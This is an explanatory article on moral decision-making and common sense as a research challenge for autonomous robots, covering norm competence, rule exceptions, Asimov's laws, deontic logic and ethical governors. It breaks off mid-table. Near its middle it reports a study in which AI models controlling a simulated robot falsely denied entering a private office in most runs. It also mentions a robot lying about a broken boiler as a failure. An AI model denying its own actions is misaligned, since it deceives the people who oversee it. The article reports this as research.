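# Moral decision-making and common sense as a grand challenge for autonomous robots

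## Why did roboticists call moral common sense a grand challenge?

Moral common sense is the everyday ability to see what a situation morally requires, including when a usual rule does not apply. Most adults use it without noticing, as when they break a promise to be on time because a stranger has fallen in the street and needs help. An autonomous robot, which senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements, has this ability only if somebody programs it in or the robot acquires it through training. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether either method can work, and about whether anyone should try.

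Researchers study the problem in two overlapping fields. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines that take right and wrong into account in their own decisions. Robot ethics is the study of how people should design, use and treat robots. For example, a hospital manager deciding whether to buy a robot for the night shift faces a question in robot ethics, while an engineer working out how that robot should decide whether to wake a sleeping patient for a pill faces a problem in machine ethics. The fields overlap because deciding to give a robot moral judgement means taking a position on how people should design robots.

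*The grand challenges of Science Robotics* (Yang, Bellingham and colleagues, January 2018) set out ten unsolved problems across robotics, three of which involve moral decision-making.

### How the list came about

Guang-Zhong Yang, the lead author, directed the Hamlyn Centre for Robotic Surgery at Imperial College London and edited *Science Robotics*, the journal that published the list. According to Axios' *The 10 challenges facing the robot future*, Yang and 16 co-authors began with an online survey open to researchers from various disciplines around the world. They vetted the answers, shortlisted 30 topics and grouped those into ten. Create Digital, the magazine of Engineers Australia, says the expert panel had ten members, fewer than the paper's 17 authors. The panel looked for topics that might bring "major breakthroughs, significant research, and/or socioeconomic impact" within five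 to ten years, or between early 2023 and early 2028.

Most of the authors are engineers or natural scientists. Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo are philosophers who work on the ethics of digital technology, and Brian Scassellati builds robots for social settings, so the group included people who could speak to the field's moral questions.

The ten challenges are new materials and fabrication methods, robots that borrow from biology, power and energy, robot swarms, navigation and exploration, AI for robotics, brain-computer interfaces, social interaction, medical robotics, and ethics and security. They are grouped by type, not ranked by importance. The abstract of *The grand challenges of Science Robotics* (2018) describes the first seven as underpinning technologies and the next two as areas of application. Ethics and security come last, under responsible innovation. The survey and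 panel could provide only informed opinion, and they did not measure how hard moral decision-making is compared with, say, developing a better battery.

### Where moral decisions enter the list

Moral common sense is a phrase from the press, not one of the ten items. Fuge, summarising the paper in *The 10 “great challenges” for robots* for the Australian magazine *Cosmos*, wrote that robots need AI that can "use common sense to make moral and social decisions". Kennerley, in *10 challenges for the future of robotics*, an account from Yang's university, summarises the same part of the paper as a call for serious thinking about how robots should decide "using moral and social reasoning", and does not mention common sense. Axios quotes the study directly on a different item, social interaction: robots will not be able to function alongside people until they can "understand human social dynamics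 and moral norms".

Calling the challenge "moral common sense" rather than "moral reasoning" changes what an engineer would have to build. Moral reasoning can mean drawing a conclusion from stated facts and principles. Common sense includes the earlier step of noticing that a moral question has come up and which facts bear on it. A robot might reason very well about a dilemma that someone types in, but still carry a tray past a person who is choking.

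Kennerley lists moral and social reasoning under AI for robotics, alongside the more modest aims of building robots that recognise their limitations, ask for help and learn. These aims are related because a robot that recognises its limitations can pass a moral question to a person. Create Digital calls ethics one of the great tests for AI and quotes the authors' prediction of "considerable and rapid progress on this front". The magazine applies the prediction to moral reasoning, although the quoted words could equally refer to progress in AI generally.

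The moral element of social interaction is the norm, a community's shared expectation about what people must, may or must not do in a given setting. Yang and his co-authors warned that people underestimate the difficulty because they read social behaviour so easily themselves. In the passages that Create Digital quotes and summarises, they add that researchers have done few comprehensive, quantitative studies of such behaviour, especially across cultures and demographic groups, so engineers have little to program from. They proposed combining several channels of perception with models that predict what people intend. Kennerley also says that a robot must allow for differences between societies and behave appropriately over a long acquaintance as well as in a quick conversation.

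The item on ethics and security deals mostly with human conduct, and so with robot ethics. Kennerley titles it "Who is responsible for a robot's actions?" and lists job losses and the misuse of AI by employers, criminal justice systems and governments. The authors also worried that people would lose skills, and argued that radiologists should go on studying images for the same reason that pilots go on landing aircraft. They borrowed a principle from Immanuel Kant, that AI should treat every human being "as always an end, and never only as a means", and applied it to how people design and use the technology. Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist and one of the authors, went further, telling Axios, "We would like robots to use principles and have values." She expected roboticists to need philosophers and psychologists for the work. Her goal is part of machine ethics, but it comes under the same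 heading as the rules for human users.

### Why the problem looked pressing

For decades, factories protected workers from robots by putting barriers around the machines. Steve Davis, a robotics researcher quoted by Create Digital, objected that this separation prevents "even the most basic of cooperation" between a worker and a machine. A barrier also avoids nearly every moral question, because nobody is close enough for the robot to hurt, neglect or offend. Without it, the robot's choices affect anyone nearby.

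Robots have been moving out of fenced-off work areas and into places they share with people. *Preparing to Design Robots for Social Contexts* describes them working alongside people in factories and warehouses, sharing streets and pavements, cleaning homes and caring for vulnerable people. It lists moral reasoning, along with human physiology and cognition, among the subjects roboticists now have to learn. The shift is still at an early stage. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, count around 5 million industrial robots in use and note that most deployed robots still repeat a single task. Humanoids are far fewer, but makers shipped about 2,500 in 2024 and a market forecast puts the 2026 figure at around 82,000.

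Designers also can't foresee what their robot will encounter outside the factory. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, explains that engineers have traditionally programmed robots by writing detailed mathematical models of the machine and its environment. This method works well in a car plant but poorly for open-ended problems and in places not designed for robots.

Robohub's *teaching robots to behave ethically* shows that moral rules are also hard to write down, because they depend on context. Speaking up is fine in some interactions and rude in others, and punching a person is acceptable only in certain roles or situations. People know at once which norms go with a place, an object or a relationship, often without conscious thought, because cues learned in many earlier encounters bring the right norms to mind. A programmer would have to list the settings as well as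 the rules, and there would always be more to add. Machine learning can avoid this problem, since a system that learns from data does not depend on its designer's list, but the designer can no longer tell in advance what the robot will do.

Another reason is that robots have bodies. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. In a factory those mistakes could cost money, and in a hospital they could kill. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice but cannot undo a movement a robot has already made. Most of the hundred mistakes would be failures of grip, balance or vision and unrelated to morals. Machine ethics is concerned with the robot that perfectly carries out a movement it should not have made. Better motors and cameras do not help with that, which is the best reason for listing moral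 decision-making as a separate problem.

### Reception

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney who had no part in the study, told *Cosmos* he agreed that ethics belongs among the grand challenges of the next few decades. But he thought the study's challenges "lack vision" and would not draw young people into robotics. He would have preferred a robot that looks for life on the moons of the solar system, or one that picks clothes up off a teenager's bedroom floor, washes and folds them, and puts them away.

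Walsh offered tidying the bedroom as a more inspiring goal than the ones on the list, but it involves much of what the list covers. The robot would have to decide whether to go in when the door is shut, what to do with a letter that falls out of a pocket, and whether to tell the parents what else it found under the bed. His complaint is more about how the challenges were presented than about which ones were chosen.

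Fuge reports that the roboticists advised taking up policy and social questions early, while the technology is still developing, and thought human ignorance deserved more worry than artificial superintelligence. Humans, they wrote, are "both problem and solution". Veloso made the same point to Axios, saying, "These robots did not come from Mars and fall on Earth." This emphasis on humans is slightly at odds with a call for robots that reason morally. If people remain the solution, one could conclude that they should keep the moral decisions too, and some philosophers do argue that robots should not be moral agents at all. The two positions are compatible if people design, limit and answer for a robot's moral judgement, and Veloso's remarks about human control suggest that she saw it that way.

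### How the challenge ranks in 2026

Nearly nine years later, the period the panel considered has a little over a year left. The broadest recent review of AI comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that began in 2014 and asks a panel of experts for a report every five years. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its 12-member panel, which included Walsh (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

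*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the report's 12 main takeaways. None of them mentions robots, embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body) or moral decisions by machines. The phrase "grand challenges" appears once, referring to the new scientific questions that AI has raised. The closest statements to the 2018 concern are that military AI has become a transformative force in active conflicts and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. AI100 covers the whole of AI, and the panel was reviewing five years in which language models, data centres and investment took most of the attention. The omission is therefore evidence about priorities and doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem.

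Lists from within robotics are a closer comparison. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and Hung, 2026) covers models that turn camera images and written or spoken instructions into robot movements. Its ten milestones include reasoning, safety and coordination with humans, but not moral decisions. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics* gives researchers in computer science and AI the task of "planning with interacting values in uncertain situations", which is a fair description of moral decision-making in engineering terms. Moral common sense has largely dropped out of these agendas as a heading, but parts of the work continue under the names of safety, human coordination and values.

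The need for moral common sense has also become more urgent. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, as saying that three years earlier he would not have expected robots in daily life within his lifetime. He now expects them in five to ten years.

### Kinds of moral machine

How much moral ability a robot needs depends on what kind of agent its makers want. The philosopher James Moor set out the standard classification, with four kinds of agent, in a 2006 article, *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*.

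An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose work has moral consequences, regardless of how it works internally. Moor's example was the robot jockey, which camel owners in Qatar adopted in place of young boys, many of whom had been trafficked.

Engineers design an implicit ethical agent to avoid harm, but the agent has no representation of harm and does no moral reasoning. A factory arm that stops when it touches a person is an example.

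An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and calculates with them. In 2010 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. When a patient refused, the robot chose whether to alert a supervisor by weighing the likely harm and lost benefit against the patient's right to decide.

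A full ethical agent has consciousness, intentions and free will, like an ordinary adult human. Robots of this kind exist only in fiction. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with two robots who each offer to die in the other's place.

Machine ethics is mainly about explicit agents. The term "artificial moral agent" usually refers to these, and means a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sorted the ways of building one into three approaches. In a top-down approach, engineers give the machine explicit moral principles or rules to apply. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral judgement from examples, feedback or experience. A hybrid approach combines the two, for instance by letting a machine learn from cases within limits its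 designers have written down.

Moor had already identified the obstacle that all of these approaches share, the computer's lack of common sense and knowledge of the world. He thought that researchers also understood ethical theory and machine learning too poorly, but he suspected that the lack of common sense and knowledge would be harder to overcome than either of those problems. He pointed out that the old medical instruction to do no harm is useless to a robot that cannot tell what counts as harm.

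## What would a robot need in order to have moral common sense?

Rachman and colleagues begin their article on robot safety with an imagined care home in 2036, where overworked staff share the corridors with humanoid robots and a resident calls out, "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." An experienced carer would deal with that request in a few seconds. A robot would need several kinds of knowledge to do the same, and a fuller version of the case helps identify them.

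### A hot bath in a care home

A woman in her eighties asks a care robot to run her a very hot bath. She is frail and slow to climb out of a tub. Diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet and lower legs, so she can't feel heat there. Her mind is clear, she has taken very hot baths all her life, and today she is cold and her hips ache. The care home has a rule against baths hotter than 44 °C. The nurse on duty is at the other end of the building.

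The robot needs some physical knowledge. For example, it needs to know that scalding water can look the same as safe water, that the injury depends on both the water's temperature and how long the skin stays in it, and that thin, old skin burns sooner than young skin.

The robot also needs facts about this resident. Most bathers who dip a foot into water that is too hot pull it out because it hurts. This resident has nerve damage and wouldn't feel the pain, so she would leave her foot in. The robot might find the nerve damage in her care notes, but probably under diabetes, with no mention of baths, so it would have to work out for itself that hot bathwater is a particular danger to her.

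Her wishes and her right to act on them also matter. An adult who understands a risk is usually entitled to take it, and a robot that overruled her at every hint of danger would be treating her like a child. But "very hot" might mean a particular temperature, or it might mean she wants her hips to stop aching, which a 43 °C bath in a well-heated room could achieve. The robot would also have to find out whether she realises that she won't feel it if the water burns her feet, because if she doesn't, her choice is based on a mistake.

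The home's norms include the temperature limit and many unwritten expectations, such as knocking, keeping the door shut and letting her undress herself if she can. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz count bathing among the kinds of intimate care in which people trust a robot and make themselves vulnerable to it, sometimes unknowingly. They add that care homes already face concerns about abuse and lack of consent, and that robots that touch people will complicate these concerns.

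Finally, the robot must know whom to ask. Arnold and Scheutz point out that a robot might be working for the person in front of it, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. The nurse can approve a change in the resident's care, but a daughter who would prefer a cooler bath for her mother may have no say. They suggest that in some conflicts the robot should withdraw from the one-to-one exchange and let the people concerned speak for themselves. The robot also needs a plan for when the nurse doesn't answer.

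A sensible robot would probably run the bath just below the temperature limit, explain why, warm the room, and offer to ask the nurse about a hotter bath.

### The components of moral competence

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, have tried to work out which abilities people use in such cases, so that engineers can build something similar. In a 2014 interview published by Brown University, just after the US Office of Naval Research funded the work, Malle said that people normally equate moral competence with doing the right thing, but he thought it also required several other abilities. Malle and Scheutz describe five components in *Learning How to Behave*: two bodies of knowledge and three activities that draw on them.

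A robot would need to know a network of norms and a moral vocabulary. The norms range from a temperature limit to knocking on a door. Without vocabulary for concepts such as "permitted", "careless", "blame" and "sorry", the robot could follow a norm but not discuss it. Malle's laboratory began to assemble such a vocabulary from thesauruses, simplified versions of English and everyday conversation.

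Moral judgement means evaluating what somebody has done against the norms. The robot would need it to judge a hurried care assistant who filled the tub without checking the temperature, and to assess its own conduct. Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* gives the hypothetical example of a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up while a cat is sitting on it. The cat leaps off and sprains an ankle. The robot has safety features, but nobody designed them for this situation, and it cannot learn to do better because it cannot tell that it has hurt anything.

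Moral decision-making means using norms to guide the robot's own actions, including when two norms conflict. Moral communication covers explaining, justifying, objecting and apologising. In the bath example, communication matters almost as much as the decision. A resident who finds the water cooler than she asked for and gets no explanation has good reason to feel ignored, even if the temperature is right.

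Malle warned engineers against trying to put moral competence into a single "moral module". He sees human moral competence as a distributed network of processes that includes perception, learning and communication as well as decisions. If he is right, engineers cannot add ethics to a care robot as the last step, because the robot's moral ability depends partly on how well it reads faces, follows speech and remembers what it has learned.

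### Context and other minds

A person who knows thousands of norms needs only a few of them at any moment. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) therefore lists context-sensitive activation as one of four properties of the human norm system. The others are flexible learning, continuous updating and structured representation, which means that norms are connected to one another.

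Cues in a situation activate norms. In the corridor, a care robot should greet the resident, face her and perhaps offer an arm. Once she steps into the bathroom and closes the door, the same greeting would be intrusive. The closed door, the sound of running water and a dressing gown on the hook together activate a different set of norms, without anyone announcing the change. A robot that stored every relevant norm but did not link them to such cues could not tell which ones applied.

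The robot would also need to infer what the resident means and what she is about to do, which it could not do from norms alone. Malle argues in his article for Robohub that people find one another fairly predictable because they assume that others have beliefs, desires and feelings, infer these quickly, and expect others to follow shared norms. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others theory of mind. Malle thinks a robot would need both theory of mind and a norm system before people would trust it with a toddler or an elderly parent.

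The robot needs such inferences at nearly every step of the bath. The resident wants to be warm. She may believe that the water is safe because it does not hurt, and she may have forgotten or never understood why that is false. A care assistant who tells the robot to give her whatever she likes may not have read the notes. Both instructions are clear if taken literally, and the robot can see what is wrong with obeying them only if it works out what the two people believe.

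In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) reported that no solid model existed of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Engineers therefore have no agreed design to copy, but they might still build norm competence by other means. A system trained on human behaviour, for example, might acquire it without anyone first having a theory of how it works.

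### When people accept queue-jumping

People also know when to set a norm aside. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied this ability using the rule against cutting in line, which almost everyone can state. They chose queues over life-and-death emergencies to observe everyday reasoning.

In 2020 they recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a queue at a deli, a single bathroom or airport security, and read short descriptions of people who wanted to go to the front. For each of the 25 cases, participants answered yes or no to whether cutting in was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off the person cutting in, various people in the queue and the queue as a whole would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in.

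Acceptance varied widely from case to case, as this selection shows.

| Queue | Reason for going to the front | Share who accepted it (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | A customer eating soup has dropped his spoon | 85% |
| Deli | A customer eating lunch wants more tap water | 56% |
| Deli | A customer is very hungry after a 24-hour medical fast | 31% |
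| Deli | A customer wants to order a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | Someone is about to vomit | 86% |
| Bathroom | Someone only needs to wash their hands | 46% |
| Airport | The flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport | The flight leaves in three hours | 19% |

Participants who applied the bare rule would have rejected every case. Awad and colleagues also considered a refined rule, that people may cut in only if they don't want the main thing the queue is for. This explains the spoon case but not others. The diabetic customer wants to buy food, which is what the deli queue is for, but nearly everyone let him through. A customer with questions about next week's catering order doesn't want to buy anything that day, but fewer than a third of participants accepted his going first.

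Psychologists often describe moral thinking as a mixture of quick rule-following and slower calculation of consequences. Awad and colleagues add reasoning about agreement to the slower kind. People may break a rule because doing so leads to a better result, as when someone shoves a stranger out of the path of a train. They may also break a rule because the person it protects would consent, as when someone takes a little coffee from a colleague who would expect the same favour in return. One way to test for agreement is universalization, asking what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had earlier proposed universalization as a mechanism of moral judgement separate from checking for harm or for a broken rule, in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020).

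The ratings support a mixture of all three. People were less likely to accept cutting in line when they thought it would leave others worse off, and of all the ratings, their answers to "what if everyone did this?" were most strongly associated with their verdicts. Verdicts about airport lines also differed from the rest in a way that suggested people were applying a simple rule, but the reasons for cutting in also varied between places, so location may not fully explain the difference. Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied the same question in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, using a virtual world where characters queue for water, and also concluded that universalization matters alongside outcomes.

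Awad and colleagues' finding that the benefit to the cutter had no effect on verdicts is harder to accept as it stands. They concluded that participants thought only about how much others would lose. Yet the diabetic and the fasting customer would hold up the deli for about the same time, and differ mainly in how badly they need food. The researchers tested the effect of benefit within each case, comparing people who gave the same cutter different ratings, so the test could not detect a difference in need between cases.

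They also built a computer model that estimates the effects of a scene from its facts, then uses those estimates to reach a verdict. It predicted about 79% of individual answers, but XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method without that structure, did about as well, so the model's accuracy is weak evidence that people reason in those steps. Another limitation is that, according to *How universal is universalization?*, evidence for this kind of reasoning had come only from English-speaking residents of the United States. A survey of what people accept also can't establish what is right.

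Rules, consequences and agreement can give different answers, which is a problem for an engineer. The 44 °C limit exists to protect the resident, and she is the one asking the robot to break it, so a simple test of agreement would favour the hot bath. The likely consequences are a strong reason to refuse. Universalization is another, because if a home gave every resident with nerve damage the temperature she asked for, some would soon be burned. Levine et al. (2024) offer a way to refine the agreement test. In their account, people imagine what everyone affected by the breach would agree to if they negotiated. The resident, if fully informed about her feet, might well settle for 43 °C and a heated room.

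*When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which Levine co-wrote, put queue cases of this kind to language models.

### Everyday tests in place of trolley problems

Public discussion of machine ethics has often centred on a very different kind of case, the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on self-driving cars adapted the problem to crashes, and the Moral Machine survey collected public judgements about such crashes online.

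Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), argued that these dilemmas are of little use to engineers and lawyers. They reasoned that people presume, rightly or wrongly, that anyone who passes a driving test has enough common sense for situations the test left out, but nobody can presume this of an automated vehicle, so its common sense has to be tested. They wanted to keep using well-chosen situations to reveal how a driver thinks, but to change the premises of the dilemmas and make the revised versions part of ordinary testing on the rules of the road. A test of this kind might put a fallen branch across the lane and check whether the car will cross a solid line to get round it, and whether it looks for oncoming traffic first.

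Unlike most of a care robot's work, the trolley problem has only two options, both terrible, with certain outcomes and no time to consult anyone. A care robot seldom knows the outcomes, usually has time, and can choose among many actions, such as using cooler water, asking a question or fetching the nurse. Much of its skill is finding options that nobody mentioned. The trolley problem doesn't test that skill, or the ability to notice that there is a moral question at all.

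Scheutz argues that any everyday situation can turn into a moral dilemma. He describes a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. The patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would be harmless, but the wireless connection is down and it can't reach the supervisor, so it must either break the rule or let the patient suffer needlessly. Scheutz thinks a human carer's choice would depend on how bad the pain was, on empathy, on willingness to disregard strict orders, and on being able to justify the breach afterwards. His example supports testing robots on ordinary scenes, as long as something goes wrong in some of them.

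### Why no list of exceptions is complete

People can't write down every exception to a rule, so a programmer has no complete list to copy. Awad and colleagues explain why with an old example from legal philosophy, a sign that bans vehicles from a park. Read literally, the sign might keep out an ambulance or a wheelchair, which should obviously be let in, and permit a drone, which may be as dangerous and disruptive as a car. Visitors rarely misunderstand the sign, because they know what the ban is for.

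Scheutz shows what happens when an engineer tries to patch a robot's rules one at a time. Suppose the robot has a rule to take a certain action in a certain situation, and the action turns out to be wrong there.

1. The engineer adds a list of forbidden actions and has the robot check it before acting. Now the robot may do nothing, which can also be wrong.
2. The engineer adds inaction to the forbidden list, so that the robot must choose the best of the permitted actions. But in some situations every action is on the list.
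3. The engineer lets the robot fall back on whichever action scores highest on its own measure of value. That measure may reflect battery use and speed and leave out harm, so the robot might call for help and wait beside a badly injured person because carrying them to hospital would use too much energy.

Each patch is reasonable but exposes a new gap. Scheutz concludes that small fixes are not enough and that the robot needs a different way of making decisions, one that represents obligations and values explicitly. He admits that this also brings problems, such as missing information and too little time to calculate.

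The bath rule has the same weakness. "Never fill the tub above 44 °C" is too strict when a cleaner wants very hot water to scrub an empty tub, so the engineer permits hotter water for cleaning. That exception should lapse if a confused resident has wandered in and might climb into the tub, unless a member of staff is standing beside her and isn't busy with someone else. The original rule can also be too lenient, because 44 °C may be too hot for a resident with a weak heart. In the 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, identified a related difficulty, which is that nobody can list everything that has to be true for an ordinary action to succeed. He called this the qualification problem.

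Training a robot on examples doesn't remove the difficulty. As Awad and colleagues point out, a system that learns from cases will go wrong when an exception looks very different from anything in its training data. Only experiments can establish how often that happens, which depends on how much data the system was trained on and how well it generalises.

Malle suggests that a practical way to simplify the problem is to teach robots only the norms of their specific roles, which is all that robots of the near future will need. A care robot can learn how to behave in a home for the elderly without learning how to behave in a kindergarten. This reduces the number of norms, but the bathroom example shows that even one room can require a chain of exceptions. The robot could also ask a person whenever it is in doubt, but it would have to recognise which cases are doubtful, because calling the nurse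 about every bath would not reduce her workload.

### Three ways to get the bath wrong

A robot that scalds the resident has failed, but the injury alone doesn't reveal what kind of failure it was.

If a robot burns a resident with nerve damage by running her bath too hot, it may have perceived something wrongly, such as by misreading the thermometer, mishearing "not hot" as "hot", or mistaking her for her neighbour. It may have measured the water correctly and recognised her, but lacked the factual knowledge that nerve damage takes away the warning that pain gives. Or it may have seen and known everything relevant but made a bad moral judgement, treating her request as a sufficient reason to run the risk. A robot that refuses her any bath, or tells her that the boiler is broken to avoid an argument, also makes a bad moral judgement, because it wrongs her even though it doesn't burn her.

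These failures need different remedies. Better cameras may fix the misreading, and access to care notes may fix the ignorance, but neither would help a robot that gives too little weight to her safety or her wishes. A tester can often tell the failures apart by giving the robot the information it might be missing. If the robot cools the water once it is told that she can't feel heat in her feet, it lacked a fact, but if it still doesn't cool the water, its judgement is probably at fault.

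Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, show that a single test can easily mix these failures. They gave Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, everyday situations first as written questions and then as scenes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always answered well in writing. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In another scene, a model denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. Better vision might prevent the error with the knife, but it would not prevent the false denials, because the model already knew or suspected what it had done.

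The categories overlap. A robot may lack information about the nerve damage because it never opened the care notes, and it may have skipped them because its decision-making did not treat a frail person in hot water as a reason to check. The missing knowledge is then partly the result of bad judgement, as it would be for a carer who had not bothered to read the file.

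## Can moral rules be written into a robot's software?

The best-known moral rules for robots are the three laws from a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov, listed in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second. This is a top-down approach in its simplest form, with a few ranked rules that apply everywhere.

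### Why Asimov's laws fail as a specification

Moor's objection to the instruction to do no harm also applies to the First Law, because the law includes no test of harm that software could run. The clause about inaction is a worse problem, because someone somewhere is always about to suffer harm that a robot could prevent. A care robot that followed the clause literally would leave its tea round to look for those people.

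Ranking Asimov's laws settles conflicts between them, though sometimes in an unacceptable way. In his 1976 story *The Bicentennial Man*, bullies order a robot to take himself apart. He must obey because the Second Law, obedience, outranks the Third, self-protection. He also can't fight back without hurting the bullies, which the First Law forbids. A robot that could refuse orders on moral grounds would need another rule.

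The ranking also doesn't help when two options break the same law. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues ask what a machine should do if it can spare either one person a grave harm or several people a lesser one. The First Law forbids both harms but gives no way to compare them. Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, raises the same objection to any hard-wired command not to hurt people. The command works if a car can steer round a cyclist, but it is useless if the car can avoid the cyclist only by swerving into a mother and child on the pavement.

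Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher who helped program the Nao medication robot, rejects any permanent ranking of duties. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) she sides with the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that all duties are prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. No duty can therefore always come first. Her co-author Michael Anderson adds that Asimov devised his laws to generate stories and seemed to spend more time on their weaknesses than on their strengths.

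### Obligations in logical notation

Researchers who want something more exact than Asimov's English often turn to deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Its basic symbol is O, so that O(a) means "a is obligatory". Two definitions supply the other terms, with ¬ standing for "not":

- F(a) = O(¬a). An action is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it.
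- P(a) = ¬O(¬a). An action is permitted if there is no obligation not to do it.

The standard version of the logic also includes the principle O(a) → P(a), which says that whatever is obligatory is permitted. This principle leaves no room for conflicting obligations.

Suppose a care robot has promised to sit with a frightened resident until the nurse comes, which gives it the obligation O(sit). An alarm goes off in another room, and the robot also has a standing obligation to respond, O(respond). It can't be in both rooms, so in this logic O(respond) implies O(¬sit). But O(sit) implies that sitting is permitted, P(sit), which is defined as ¬O(¬sit). The robot's rules therefore imply both O(¬sit) and its negation. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the software could derive an obligation to do anything.

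A person in the robot's place would respond to the alarm and apologise afterwards. To do the same, a robot needs a way to decide which obligation takes priority, and the systems researchers have built differ mainly in what they base this decision on.

### A check before the weapon fires

Researchers generally credit the first working example of ethical reasoning in a machine to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2009 he and his colleagues described an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, named after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor is a separate module between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It works in five steps.

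1. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It loads the rules in force. The laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires special permission from two people. The rules of engagement change with each mission.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one.
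4. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires an attack, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does least damage to bystanders and buildings. If even that is too much for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.

One prohibition protects cultural property. In deontic notation it would be written as target identified ∧ target near a cultural landmark → F(attack), where ∧ means "and". Prohibitions always override obligations, so the contradiction in the alarm example can't arise. Like Asimov, Arkin's group used a fixed ranking, but applied it to much narrower rules.

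They demonstrated the governor on a simulated pilotless aircraft carrying missiles and bombs. To give the governor something to stop, they set the aircraft's controller to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside the kill zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood close to a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy itself, and one required the aircraft to do so. The governor rejected weapon release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the flats, and found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the programmers' table listed low collateral damage as acceptable for a target of that importance. The figures for weapons and acceptable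 damage were invented for the demonstration.

These runs show that the checks work in the right order when the statements fed into them are true. The simulator supplied those statements, and the group called it a major assumption that robots would one day be able to tell fighters from civilians with a reliable measure of certainty. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the system was a proof of concept "not intended to be fielded". He thought it impossible to capture all the laws of war, let alone all of morality, and wanted such systems confined to narrow tasks such as clearing a building.

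Arkin's group also added a component modelled on guilt. If an attack does more damage than the robot estimated, this component makes the robot less likely to fire in similar circumstances, until it stops firing at all. The component can only make the robot more cautious. Arkin said the group kept other machine learning out of the military version because they feared a robot would start to generalise about targets in the field.

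They later adapted the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, so carers miss the usual signs of emotion and the relationship suffers. The new governor uses rules from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war, and the robot steps in if, for example, the patient and carer start shouting at each other. When Arkin spoke to Weng, the group was testing it with people aged 50 or over and had not yet tried it with patients.

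### Weighing duties when a patient refuses a pill

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give each possible action a score for every duty it affects, rather than ranking the duties in a fixed order. The score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The robot then compares two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other.

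In their example, a patient refuses medicine, and the robot can either notify a supervisor or accept the refusal. If missing the dose would do some harm, notifying scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting the patient's autonomy, written (1, −1). Accepting the refusal scores (−1, 1). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2), so notifying is two points better on preventing harm and two points worse on respecting autonomy.

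The duties do not simply add up, or this case would be a tie. Instead the robot applies a principle with three clauses. Adding a third duty, to do the patient good, the principle prefers one action to another if any of these holds:

- it is at least 1 point better on preventing harm
- it is at least 3 points better on doing good
- it is no more than 1 point worse on preventing harm, no more than 3 points worse on doing good, and no more than 1 point worse on autonomy.

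The first row below is the Andersons' case, with a zero added for the third duty. The other two rows apply their principle to made-up cases. Scores are in the order harm, good, autonomy.

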